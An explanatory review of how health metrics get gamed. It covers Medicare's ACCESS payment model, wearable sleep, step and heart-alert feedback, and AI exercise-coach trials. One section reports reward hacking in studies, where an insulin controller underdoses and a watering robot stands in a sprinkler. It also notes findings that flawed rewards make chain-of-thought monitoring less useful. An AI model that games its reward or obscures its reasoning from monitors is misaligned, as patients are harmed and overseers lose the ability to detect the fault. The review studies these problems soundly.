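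Reaching the threshold of half isn't easy, because a patient who misses one target counts as a failure. If patients had an 80 percent chance of meeting each of four unrelated targets, only 41 percent would meet all four. But a company that expects to reach the threshold has a financial incentive to concentrate on patients who are close to their targets and neglect the rest. CMS plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients are, which should weaken that incentive.

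ACCESS also makes it harder to raise a score by excluding patients. Those who quit or stop responding stay in the calculation, and a missing final measurement counts as a failure. Only patients who move out of the company's area or lose their eligibility are left out. Patients can report their own weight and symptoms, but not their blood pressure or laboratory results. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* adds random audits, a physician responsible for each company's care, and checks for excessive treatment. CMS can expel a company that treats patients excessively.

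The readings at the start and end of the year look more vulnerable. Rewarding improvement gives companies less reason to avoid very ill patients, as CMS intends, but it also makes a high starting value useful to them. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure is usually about 145 but reads 155 on the first visit because she hurried from the parking lot. If it happens to be 140 a year later, the company gets its 15-point improvement without doing anything. This is regression to the mean, and the payment formula has no control group to correct for it.

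Companies have some choice over when to take the final reading. In its request for applications, CMS wanted final results at the end of the 12 months to make sure that improvements lasted. Under the later payment rules, companies can submit them up to 90 days early, or 180 days early for pain and mental health, and a success still counts if the patient worsens afterward. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure averages 135 and typically varies by 8 points from one reading to the next. A single reading has a 27 percent chance of being below 130. If the company could choose the lowest of five readings taken on different days, the chance would be 79 percent.

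CMS is better able to find out whether the model works than the British government was. In the first year it randomly assigns one in ten eligible applicants to a control group, who must wait 12 months to join. A company could still earn money from lucky readings, but they wouldn't make the whole model look effective. The evaluation will also examine Medicare claims and surveys, so it could detect harm that the paid measures don't capture.

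One smaller payment rewards activity instead of results. A clinician outside the company can bill about $30, up to three times a year, for reviewing and documenting a patient's progress, plus about $10 for helping the patient get started. NCPA, an association of community pharmacists, advertises this to its members in *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) as $100 per patient for "just three patient engagements a year". This isn't improper, but the number of reviews will be a poor measure of whether they helped.

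The model was still growing in late 2026. PALTmed (2026) reported in April that CMS had accepted more than 150 organizations, most of which had never served Medicare patients. Counsel Health (2026), which describes itself as "AI-native", said in a press release that it plans to join in early 2027 and work with the maker of the Oura ring. By November, Medicare was mailing letters about the model to patients. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that tracks for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use and quitting tobacco will open in the spring. CMS may also add a measure of fitness or physical activity, which could bring the problem of fake steps into Medicare. Nobody yet knows whether companies are gaming the targets, because even the first patients to enroll can't have final results before January 2027.

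### A simulated insulin controller

Gaming is easier to study in an algorithm than in a clinic, because researchers can set the algorithm's reward themselves and watch what it does, instead of guessing at motives. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained an algorithm to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin. Every five minutes, the algorithm receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose. It learns by trial and error which doses bring the most reward.

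In this early version, the proxy was a medical measure of the risk from unhealthy glucose levels, and the true objective was to keep treatment cheap for a patient with little money. Larger neural networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so the extra insulin would pay for itself only if it prevented about one visit per 4,200 units. It prevented too few, and treatment became more expensive. Whether that is a failure depends on the goal, since the patient was safer but had to spend more.

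*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the roles, which makes the task more relevant to health metrics. The true objective was the patient's health, and the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. When an ordinary controller chose the doses, higher proxy scores went with better health. But when an algorithm maximized the proxy, it gave too little insulin, and glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

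| Controller | Health score in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual doses | −73.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual combinations of patient state and dose | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health | −43.4 |

Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when optimizing a proxy of this kind leaves the true objective worse off than the ordinary controller did. The algorithm trained on the proxy alone meets that definition, since its health score was about eight times as far below zero as the ordinary controller's.

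One remedy, penalizing the algorithm for doses that the ordinary controller wouldn't choose, did no better than the ordinary controller. The algorithm makes 288 decisions a day, so doses that are each only slightly too small can together let the patient's glucose drift a long way. A more successful remedy also penalizes the algorithm for bringing the patient into states that the ordinary controller rarely reaches. It achieved 86 percent of the improvement that came from training directly on health.

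In that method, the algorithm maximizes

proxy score − λ × √D, where λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

D measures how different the new combinations of state and dose are from the ordinary ones, σ is the usual spread of the proxy, and r is the proxy's correlation with the true objective under the ordinary controller. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. At a correlation of 0.9, λ is 0.44σ, and at 0.99 it is 0.14σ. D is hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the two controllers' behavior and used its output to estimate the penalty.

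The results in the table somewhat overstate how well the remedy would work in practice. For each type of penalty, they show the strength that gave the best health score, and a designer who could measure health that well wouldn't need a proxy. The method also needs an ordinary controller that is already reasonably safe. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty can prevent reward hacking, but not that it will always improve health.

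Like the British doctors, the insulin controller optimized what the reward counted and neglected the rest, without falsifying any readings. The same paper includes a closer equivalent of the phone rocker, a simulated robot meant to water tomatoes. Its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered, and training on that proxy made the robot worse at watering them. The fault lay entirely with the reward, since the robot had no intention to deceive.

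More capable algorithms can make these problems worse. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, a video game and diabetes. Performance on the true objective fell in five of them, and in four of those it dropped suddenly as the networks grew, so tests on a small network would have given little warning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that training a language model on a flawed reward also makes its written reasoning less useful for detecting the problem.

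## Sleep scores, heart alerts and calorie counts: effects on anxiety

People may react badly to seeing a health measure even when nobody games it. Someone who wakes to a sleep score of 48 may feel tired all day, but a low score often follows a bad night, so it's hard to tell which caused the tiredness. Researchers have separated the two effects by showing people false numbers, and these experiments provide the best evidence that seeing a number can itself affect people. The evidence on heart alerts and calorie counts is mostly weaker, because people usually choose whether to use the device.

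### False sleep scores

Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, tested how preset sleep scores affected 22 university students and staff with insomnia. Participants wore a motion sensor on the wrist for three nights. Each morning, a small display by the bed showed a sleep quality score that the researchers had chosen in advance, either 1 out of 5 ("poor") or 4 ("good"). The sensor recorded an average of 7.2 hours of sleep before a poor score and 7.3 before a good one. After a poor score, participants still reported more sleepiness and more negative thoughts, and they paid more attention to signs of tiredness, such as sore eyes. They also relied more on coping habits such as napping and canceling plans, which can keep insomnia going because people who cancel plans don't find out that they would have managed.

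In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018) repeated the idea with 63 people with insomnia. At each person's usual rising time, a watch displayed false feedback about sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. It showed 31 people a good result and 32 a bad one. Participants rated their symptoms just before the feedback, at noon, at three o'clock and in a laboratory that evening. By then, those who had seen a bad result felt 0.79 standard deviations less alert and 0.55 more tired than those who had seen a good one. The 0.79 gap means that the average person who saw a bad result felt less alert than about 79 percent of those who saw a good one.

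Their performance did not detectably suffer. The groups differed by 0.12 standard deviations on a computerized test of vigilance, but with 63 people the margin of error is about half a standard deviation either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate impairment. Everyone also received feedback, so some of the gap in alertness may have arisen because good feedback made people feel better, rather than because bad feedback made them feel worse.

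A single bad sleep score may have little effect. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, emailed 54 self-described good sleepers a false score, either 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or 22 with an unhappy one. Over the next week, the two groups did not differ significantly in bedtime worry, anxiety or self-reported sleep. These good sleepers averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire on which a score above 5 indicates a significant sleep problem, and Semler and Harvey's patients averaged 9.6, so the contrast between the studies doesn't show that bad scores affect only people with insomnia. The two studies' results may differ because an email is easier to ignore than a score on waking, or because Robson and colleagues didn't measure daytime tiredness.

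### False step counts

Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with step counts in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*. They gave 162 adults an Apple Watch for five weeks and hid the step count for the first week. After that, 41 people saw their true count, 40 saw a count 40 percent too low (4,200 for someone who walked 7,000 steps), and 40 saw one 40 percent too high. The other 41 saw their true count, watched short videos about how beliefs can affect health, and did exercises that encouraged them to count housework and other everyday effort as activity.

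| Average change during the study | True count | Count too low | Count too high | True count and videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (5-point scale) | 0.15 better | 0.04 worse | 0.10 better | 0.20 better |
| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | 0.8 higher | 3.9 higher | 3.6 higher | 0.9 higher |
| Average blood pressure (mm Hg) | 2.4 lower | 1.7 higher | 1.0 higher | 1.3 higher |
| Actual steps a day | 211 more | no change | 275 fewer | 166 more |

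People who saw a falsely low count finished with significantly worse mental health, lower self-esteem, a higher heart rate and higher blood pressure than those who saw their true count. They also reported eating more fatty food and less fresh produce. None of the groups significantly changed how much they walked.

The effects on the heart are doubtful. Heart rate rose almost as much in people who saw inflated counts, who had no reason to feel inactive. Blood pressure fell only in the group that saw the true count and rose a little in the other three, so the true-count group may have been unusual. Both differences only just reached statistical significance. Zahrt and colleagues tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe all their results as preliminary. The findings on mood and diet fit the explanation better, but they are self-reported.

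Commercial watches don't deliberately undercount steps by 40 percent, but a goal of 10,000 steps, which some critics consider arbitrary, can also make 7,000 look inadequate. The videos may have countered that impression, since people who watched them came to see their activity as more adequate, and reported better everyday functioning, than people who saw only the true count.

### Orthosomnia

Some people become so preoccupied with achieving perfect sleep that the effort itself distresses them. *Orthosomnia* (2017), by the sleep researcher Kelly Baron and colleagues, named this condition and described three patients who wanted treatment for problems they had diagnosed from their trackers. According to Rush University's *Sleep trackers can prompt sleep problems*, the researchers modeled the name on orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating. Three cases show that the problem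 exists, but not how common it is or whether trackers cause it.

Trying harder usually helps people walk more, but it can make sleep worse. Pham (2026) explains in *Orthosomnia* that sleep depends partly on not trying, and that pursuing a perfect night leads people to monitor themselves and worry about normal variation. Suppose a woman goes to bed an hour early to improve her score. If she isn't sleepy, she lies awake, gets a lower score and goes to bed even earlier the next night.

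Estimates of how many people have orthosomnia depend heavily on how strictly researchers define it. In *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 523 adults, mostly young women. They counted people as having orthosomnia if they regularly used a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, did not have severe general anxiety, and scored above a cutoff on a questionnaire about sleep worries that runs from 10 to 50. The share who qualified was 3.0 percent with a cutoff of 40, 8.6 percent with 35, and 14.0 percent with 30.

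The highest estimate is hard to take seriously, because 30 was also the median score among people who didn't use a tracker, so about half of them worried that much about sleep too. None of the criteria require the tracker to have caused the worry, so someone who bought one to find out why they had slept badly for years could qualify. Tracker users had a higher median score, 35, but this may be because worried people are more likely to buy trackers.

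### How accurately trackers measure sleep

Sleep laboratories use polysomnography, which records brain waves and other signals, whereas a wrist tracker infers sleep from movement and pulse. As *Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia decreases the discrepancy* points out, a motion sensor can mistake someone lying still but awake for someone asleep. In studies cited by Semler and Harvey, motion sensors detected 87 to 99 percent of sleep but only 28 to 90 percent of time awake.

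Suppose a tracker correctly identifies 95 percent of the time someone is asleep and 50 percent of the time they are awake. A man with insomnia spends eight hours in bed and sleeps for 6.5 of them. The tracker reports 0.95 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 6.9 hours, about 25 minutes too much. His wife sleeps for 7.75 of her eight hours, and the tracker reports 7.5, about 15 minutes too little. Their sleep differs by 75 minutes, but the tracker shows a difference of only 34. The manufacturer could still truthfully say that the tracker classified 87 percent of his night correctly.

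Distinguishing light, deep and dreaming sleep is harder. *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables* (Spina, Andrillon and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of a headband that records brain waves. The headband's classification of wakefulness and sleep stages matched laboratory scoring 83.5 percent of the time, so it would misclassify about 79 minutes of an eight-hour night. A wristband, which can't record brain waves, is unlikely to do better. Someone upset because their wristband shows ten minutes less deep sleep than the night before may well be reacting to measurement error.

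Even so, tracker data can help people with insomnia if somebody explains it. Spina and colleagues randomly assigned 113 people with significant insomnia symptoms to two groups. Everyone had a Fitbit and could also wear the headband. One group saw its data, received weekly reports and had a session with a trainee psychologist about why device readings differ from people's own impressions. The other group received general sleep education and could not see its data. After five weeks, insomnia was 0.51 standard deviations less severe in the first group than in the second, but anxiety and depression did not differ meaningfully.

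The trial can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the explanation. It also excluded anyone who had used either device in the previous month, so it provides little evidence about people already preoccupied with their scores. Fitbits tend to overestimate sleep in people with insomnia, so some of the reassurance may have come from inaccurate data.

### Heart alerts

Many watches now check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. It often comes and goes without symptoms, so an alert can reveal a case the wearer would otherwise miss. The American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026) describes a Dutch trial of 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke and no known atrial fibrillation. Half wore an Apple Watch for at least 12 hours a day for six months, and the other half received usual care. Doctors found atrial fibrillation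 in 9.6 percent of the watch group and 2.3 percent of the usual-care group, or one extra case for about every 14 people with a watch, according to epocrates' *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (2026).

Finding more cases is only a proxy for preventing strokes, and the trial was too small to show whether it prevented any. *The impact of screening-detected atrial fibrillation on quality of life* (2025) says screening may reduce strokes but calls its adverse effects "largely unknown".

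*Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (Rosman, Lampert and colleagues, 2024), the study most often cited on anxiety, surveyed 172 patients who already had atrial fibrillation at a North Carolina clinic and linked their answers to medical records. The 83 who had used a wearable were more preoccupied with their heart symptoms than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation, and more concerned about their treatment. One in five users reported intense fear and anxiety after an irregular rhythm alert, but 64 percent said their device made them feel safe, according to AJMC's *Wearable Devices Heighten Symptom Monitoring, Health Care Visits for Atrial Fibrillation* (2024).

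Over nine months, patients who used a wearable averaged 4.05 visits, tests and procedures for atrial fibrillation, compared with 2.70 for similar patients who didn't. They were also more likely to have an ablation, in which doctors destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop the irregular rhythm.

UNC School of Medicine announced these results under the title *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety*, but the study's design can't support that claim. Patients with worse symptoms have more reason to see a cardiologist and to buy a watch, and a patient considering an ablation might buy one to record episodes. The researchers matched users with similar non-users, but they surveyed patients only once, so they couldn't compare anyone's anxiety before and after getting the device. Only 24 percent of the patients they invited responded, and the most worried may have been more likely to respond.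 The extra visits may also have been useful. Rosman and colleagues call for randomized trials to measure the overall effect.

False alerts are a clearer potential harm, since they can cause worry without a diagnosis. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) followed stroke survivors who wore a Samsung watch and a more accurate chest patch for 14 days. Of 85 people with a watch, 15 received an alert, and the patch found no atrial fibrillation in 10 of them. Anxiety scores changed no more in those 10 people than in people without alerts, but their ratings of their own physical health fell by 7.5 points relative to the others. The fall was 14 points among the five people who had more than two false alerts and 1 point among the five who had one or two.

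This group had only ten people, and the researchers could not adjust for other differences between them and the rest. Other irregular beats triggered 11 of the 35 false alerts. These beats can cause symptoms, so some people may have felt worse because of their hearts rather than their watches. Motion and poor signals caused most of the other false alerts. A better algorithm, applied to the recordings afterward, would have reduced the total from 35 to 6.

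Alerts are much rarer among ordinary users. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reviews the Apple Heart Study, in which 2,161 of 419,297 people, about one in 194, received an irregular pulse alert, typically over four months. Alerts that coincided with a recording from a patch were correct 84 percent of the time. If that rate applied to everyone who received an alert, about 350 people in the study would have had a false one.

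Users can also frighten themselves without an alert. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a healthy 27-year-old man with chest pain who went to an emergency department in a panic after misreading normal recordings from his watch. A chatbot that gives someone's heart data an alarming grade might have the same effect. In interviews for *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, patients said they felt safe when the watch classified a recording as normal and anxious when it didn't. Some patients with atrial fibrillation also use their data to decide what to change in their daily lives. In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, one patient said that more frequent episodes were a reason to cut down on alcohol, caffeine and stress.

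### Calorie counting and eating disorders

Users of calorie-tracking apps log everything they eat and see the total against a daily limit. Self-monitoring is one of the better-supported ways to change habits. *Perceptions of Dietary mHealth Apps Among Adolescents* cites an analysis of 122 diet and exercise programs in which self-monitoring explained more of the differences in results than any other technique. The worry is that calorie tracking teaches people to decide how much to eat by calorie counts instead of hunger, and encourages food restriction in those who already practice it.

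For *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, Eikey (2021) interviewed 24 college women with symptoms of an eating disorder. The women said that diet and fitness apps had triggered or worsened their symptoms, and described fixating on numbers and using the apps too much. Interviews can show how an app might cause harm, but not how often it does.

Surveys of larger groups give mixed results. *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, a systematic review, includes a survey by Wallace in which people who used calorie trackers had considerably more disordered eating (a standardized coefficient of 0.43, where 0 means no association). In a survey by Simpson, the coefficient for calorie trackers was only 0.04, though people who used them did restrict their diets more. In a study by Berry and colleagues, which followed people over time, those who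 tracked more than usual at one point in the day tended to restrain their eating more at the next. This didn't carry over to the following day, and people who tracked more often did not restrain their eating more on average. Comparing people with themselves rules out fixed differences between them, but tracking still may not cause the restraint, because someone who plans a light dinner may also log lunch more carefully.

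Hahn and colleagues randomly assigned some college women to track their diets with the app MyFitnessPal and found that tracking did not increase their risk of an eating disorder. *Social media use and weight bias internalization* reports that this trial, the Tracking Our Lives Study, had 200 participants and excluded women who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder, scored high on a questionnaire about eating disorder symptoms, or had tracked their diets in the past year.

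The surveys and the trial can both be right. Suppose a college has 1,000 women, of whom 100 are at high risk of an eating disorder. Sixty of these use a calorie tracker, as do 180 of the other 900. A survey would find that 25 percent of users are at high risk (60 out of 240), compared with about 5 percent of non-users (40 out of 760), even if the app had never harmed anyone. Now suppose the app makes 12 of the 60 high-risk users worse. A trial that recruited only from the other 900 would miss this harm, however many women took part. So the trial offers some reassurance about recommending an app to low-risk students, but not about promoting it to everybody.

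The evidence on mood is less reassuring, even for low-risk students. *Effectiveness of mHealth interventions targeting physical activity, sedentary behaviour, sleep or nutrition*, a pooled analysis of trials in young people, lists the Hahn trial among those in which eating disorder measures improved but anxiety and depression scores got worse. The analysis suggests that focusing too narrowly on eating can make young people more anxious or depressed, which is one reason to measure mood too.

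Weighing oneself may carry less risk than counting calories. *Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes* uses data from a 12-month trial and concludes that self-monitoring with limited, unobtrusive reminders does not contribute to disordered eating. But participants chose how consistently to log their weight, and those who found it upsetting may have stopped.

### Measurement and enjoyment

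Measuring an activity can also make it less enjoyable without making anyone anxious. Jordan Etkin, a marketing researcher at Duke University, ran six experiments in which people colored, read or walked, with or without a measure of how much they had done. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that people did more when they tracked the activity but could enjoy it less, and did less of it once the tracking stopped. Etkin's 2016 abstract, quoted in officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*, explains that measurement draws attention to output, which makes enjoyable activities "feel more like work".

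Etkin's experiments suggest that counting alone can displace people's own reasons for exercising, as payments may do, so a free step counter could have the same problem as an insurer's rewards. But in the Singapore trial, people who got a tracker without rewards stayed more active than people who never had one, even after most had stopped wearing it. Many people also walk to get to work or to lose weight, and they have less enjoyment to lose than someone coloring for fun.

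Some people seem to find numbers motivating. In *Living by the numbers*, two online experiments with 331 people found that seeing data about themselves made participants expect to be more motivated to get fit and to reduce their carbon footprint. This is compatible with Etkin's results, since participants there also did more while they were tracking. However, expected motivation is a poor predictor of whether people will still be walking in a year.

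### Who appears to be at risk

People who are already anxious about what a device measures seem most likely to be harmed by it. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire with statements such as "My friends and family get annoyed by how much I talk about sleep". Among 473 British adults, those with higher scores tended to be more perfectionist and to have more health anxiety and symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder. The final version has no statements about tracking sleep with devices, because only two of them clustered together and the researchers required at least five for a separate scale. Answers to those two were only loosely correlated with the rest (0.33 and 0.36), so preoccupation with sleep may be mainly a trait that people bring to a tracker. Age and sex seem to matter less. Jahrami and colleagues found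 no significant difference by either, though few of their participants were older adults or men.

The main worry about calorie counting is its effect on people with a current or past eating disorder, or with early symptoms of one. Hahn and colleagues excluded them from their study for this reason, and Eikey's interviews suggest the worry is justified.

There is less evidence about who copes badly with heart alerts. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* suggests that older people and those less comfortable with technology may struggle to interpret them, but gives no data for this. In *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients*, Otabil, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that among stroke survivors who received smartwatches, those who engaged more with technology reported better physical well-being. This is consistent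 with the suggestion, though healthier patients may use more technology. The results of Tran and colleagues suggest that repeated false alarms matter more than a single one.

A company could easily miss the harm if only a minority of users are vulnerable. Suppose a sleep app makes 5% of users much more anxious, by 0.8 standard deviations, and the other 95% slightly calmer, by 0.04. Average anxiety would rise by only 0.002 standard deviations. To notice the problem, the company would have to look separately at users who were perfectionist or slept badly before they installed the app, or count how many of all its users became much more anxious.

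## Trials of AI coaches for exercise and diabetes prevention

An AI coach can adapt its advice to each person, which should in principle make it more useful than a fixed step goal or a weekly class. Three randomized trials published in 2025 and 2026 tested such coaches. In the largest, Fitbit users who received messages chosen by an algorithm walked 200 to 300 more steps a day than people who received no messages, but after two months the algorithm was not clearly better than choosing messages at random. A much smaller trial found no sign that a chatbot got people to exercise more, though their attitudes to exercise seemed to improve. In the third, people at risk of diabetes who used an app reached weight and blood sugar targets about as often as those with human coaches. None of the trials was large or long enough to show whether AI coaching prevents disease.

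### How PEARL chose its messages

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google trial of 13,463 American Fitbit users aged 22 to 60 who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups for 60 days in the first half of 2024. The control group received no messages. The other three groups received one message a day in the Fitbit app from the same set of 155, and differed only in how the software chose it.

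Each choice combined one of six themes with one of two delivery times, 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., giving 12 possible actions. The themes were ability, perceived benefit, planning, prioritization, physical opportunity (such as having somewhere to walk) and social opportunity. After the software selected a theme, it picked a message on that theme at random. Behavioral scientists wrote most of the messages and checked the rest, which a language model generated.

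In the random group, the theme and time of each message were random. In the fixed-rule group, the software followed rules based on a survey that people filled in at the start, and these rules stayed the same for the whole trial. For example, someone who scored 2 out of 5 for planning and 4 for ability had barrier scores of 3 and 1 (5 minus each score), so they received planning messages three times as often as ability messages.

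In the fourth group, a learning algorithm (a contextual bandit) chose the messages. Its reward was the percentage change in steps over the 24 hours after a message, compared with the person's usual count for that type of day before the trial. For example, the reward is 10 percent whether a person's weekday steps rise from their usual 5,000 to 5,500 or from their usual 2,500 to 2,750.

Every night the software updated its predictions using data from the whole group. For each person it estimated the reward of all 12 actions from facts such as age, weight, recent steps and the previous week's messages. It chose the action with the highest estimate 70 or 80 percent of the time and otherwise picked one of the 12 at random to keep learning. All 12 actions sent a message, so the algorithm could not learn to skip days when a message would only annoy someone.

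### What the algorithm added

In the first month, the algorithm group's daily steps rose by 296 more than the control group's, 218 more than the random group's and 238 more than the fixed-rule group's. By the second month all three gaps had narrowed. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

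| Comparison in the second month | Extra steps a day | P-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm vs no messages | 210 | 0.012 | Not a primary comparison |
| Fixed rules vs no messages | 75 | 0.364 | Not a primary comparison |
| Random vs no messages | 63 | 0.452 | 0.602 |
| Algorithm vs random | 147 | 0.076 | 0.195 |
| Algorithm vs fixed rules | 135 | 0.098 | 0.195 |
| Fixed rules vs random | 12 | 0.883 | 0.883 |

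None of PEARL's four primary comparisons was significant. Researchers name primary comparisons in advance so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterward. They also adjust the p-values, because making several comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. The 210-step gain over no messages was not a primary comparison, and applying the same adjustment to all six comparisons in the table would raise its p-value from 0.012 to about 0.07.

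Lee and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the primary outcome was not significant, but their abstract omits this and emphasizes the gain over the control group. The abstract of the version that the Journal of Medical Internet Research accepted in August 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), does the same. It reports the same step gains and concludes that the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules". That was true in the first month, but the abstract gives two months as the time point for the primary outcome, and by then the advantage over fixed rules could have been due to chance.

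Both abstracts also report a sustained gain of 208 steps a day, from a model of daily counts. In that model, 208 is the gap at the start of the trial, and it shrinks by 0.6 steps each day, to about 172 by day 60. This decline could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with the random group is the fairest test of whether the learning helped, because both groups received a message every day. The margin of error runs from 15 fewer steps to about 310 more, so the algorithm may well have helped. The algorithm was also still experimenting on roughly a quarter of days. If a message affects only the day it arrives, an algorithm that always followed its best prediction would have gained about 196 steps over random choice (147 / 0.75).

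The fixed rules did no better than random selection, although they were based on an established theory of behavior and each person's answers. They sent the most messages about physical opportunity, which users rated worst. Some of those messages were written as if everyone had sidewalks or stairs nearby. Users liked messages about ability best, and the algorithm sent about 10 percent more of them than the random group received.

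Users' approval is weak evidence that the messages worked, though. In the exit survey, 78 percent of the algorithm group and 74 percent of the random group said they would recommend the messages to friends or family starting to get fit, but so did 49 percent of the control group, who had never received any.

### A gain of 664 steps without a control group

In the month before the trial, the people in the analysis averaged 5,618 steps a day. In the first month of messages, the algorithm group averaged 6,282, an apparent gain of 664. But people who received no messages also increased their average, to 6,050, so about two thirds of that gain (432 steps) occurred without coaching. A company that ran no control group could have advertised the full 664 steps as the effect of its coaching.

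Longer days could have contributed to the rise in the control group, since people joined between February and June. Regression to the mean could have too, since the analysis included only those who had averaged fewer than 8,000 steps in the month before, as could joining a study of exercise.

Subtracting 432 from 664 leaves 232 steps, while the trial's estimate is 296. The published figures imply that the control group started about 60 steps higher than the algorithm group, and the trial's method allows for this by comparing how much each group changed:

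(algorithm after − algorithm before) − (control after − control before)

In the second month, subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a difference of 148 steps, while this method gives 210. Both methods are fair on average because assignment was random. A common compromise, which adjusts only partly for the starting point, would give a figure between the two.

Even an extra 200 steps a day would be worthwhile across a large population if people sustained it for years. But the estimated gain over no messages fell by 29 percent from the first month to the second, although two months are too short to establish a trend.

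### People missing from the analysis

The results cover 7,711 of the 13,463 people in the trial, or 57 percent, although the 2025 paper reports 68 percent. Two filters excluded most of the others, and they carry different risks.

One filter excluded people whose Fitbits had recorded 8,000 or more steps a day before the trial, whatever they had said when they signed up. This is harmless, because no message could affect steps already taken. The other filter kept only people who had at least seven days with 500 or more steps in the month before the trial and in each month of it. This could bias the results, because messages can influence who keeps wearing a tracker.

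Suppose 1,000 people use an app that has no effect on walking and another 1,000 serve as controls. In each group, half walk 1,000 steps a day more than before and half walk 1,000 fewer, so neither average changes. But the app's reminders embarrass users who are walking less, and 300 of them stop wearing the tracker, compared with 100 in the control group. Among those who remain, the app group has 500 people walking more and 200 walking less, an average gain of 429 steps. The control group has 500 walking more and 400 walking less, an average gain of 111, so the app appears to add 318 steps a day.

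PEARL's analysis included a smaller share of the control group (55 percent) than of the algorithm group (59 percent), perhaps because people who received nothing saw little reason to stay. If the control participants who left were walking less than before, their absence made the control group look better and hid part of the algorithm's benefit, whereas if they were walking more, it exaggerated the benefit.

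The unequal losses alone can't plausibly explain the result. The extra people kept in the algorithm group make up about 6 percent of those analyzed, and they would have had to gain about 3,300 steps a day more than everyone else to produce a 210-step difference. The result could still be biased if similar numbers of people left each group for different reasons. Outsiders can't check for this because the data and code are proprietary. The two researchers who verified the main results were Google employees at the time.

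The paper also gives conflicting averages for how many steps the 7,711 people took each day before the trial. The average is 5,618 in the text but about 7,200 in the table of baseline characteristics, which lists a standard deviation of about 3,000. The table can't be right if everyone averaged fewer than 8,000 steps, because the standard deviation for an average of 7,200 could then be at most about 2,400. The table may include people whom the researchers later excluded.

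Finally, the Fitbit supplied both the algorithm's reward and the trial's main outcome. In the Singapore trial of cash for walking, the Fitbits overstated the gain, probably because paid participants wore them for more of the day. A daily message is a weaker inducement than money, but even a small increase in wear time would raise the step count. Someone who takes 6,000 steps over 15 waking hours averages 400 an hour, so wearing the tracker for another half hour a day would add about 200 recorded steps without any extra walking. An algorithm that maximizes recorded steps could learn to favor messages that prompt people to put the tracker on. There is no evidence that this happened in PEARL, but giving a few hundred participants a sealed monitor could have ruled it out.

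### Bloom and the limits of a small trial

PEARL's algorithm could only choose among existing messages, whereas a language model can ask people what they want and respond to their answers. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested an iPhone app with a chatbot called Beebo, which talks to users about their goals, draws up a weekly exercise plan with them and sends encouragement. The four-week trial in 2025 included 54 people who owned an Apple Watch and were not very active. Twenty-six used the full app. The other 28 used a version without a language model, which still had weekly plans, reminders and a lock-screen picture of a garden that grew as they exercised.

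The share of people who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose in both groups, from 31 to 74 percent with the chatbot and from 41 to 71 percent without it. The trial had no group without an app, so these increases are before-after comparisons. The participants had volunteered because they were considering or trying to do more exercise, and they received $126 to $250 for taking part.

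The paper reports an overall rise of 1,680 steps a day, but its separate estimates are 994 for the chatbot group and 1,648 for the group without the chatbot. The overall figure can't be an average of the two because it is higher than both. In the model as the paper describes it, 1,680 is the rise in the group without the chatbot, projected back to the start of the study.

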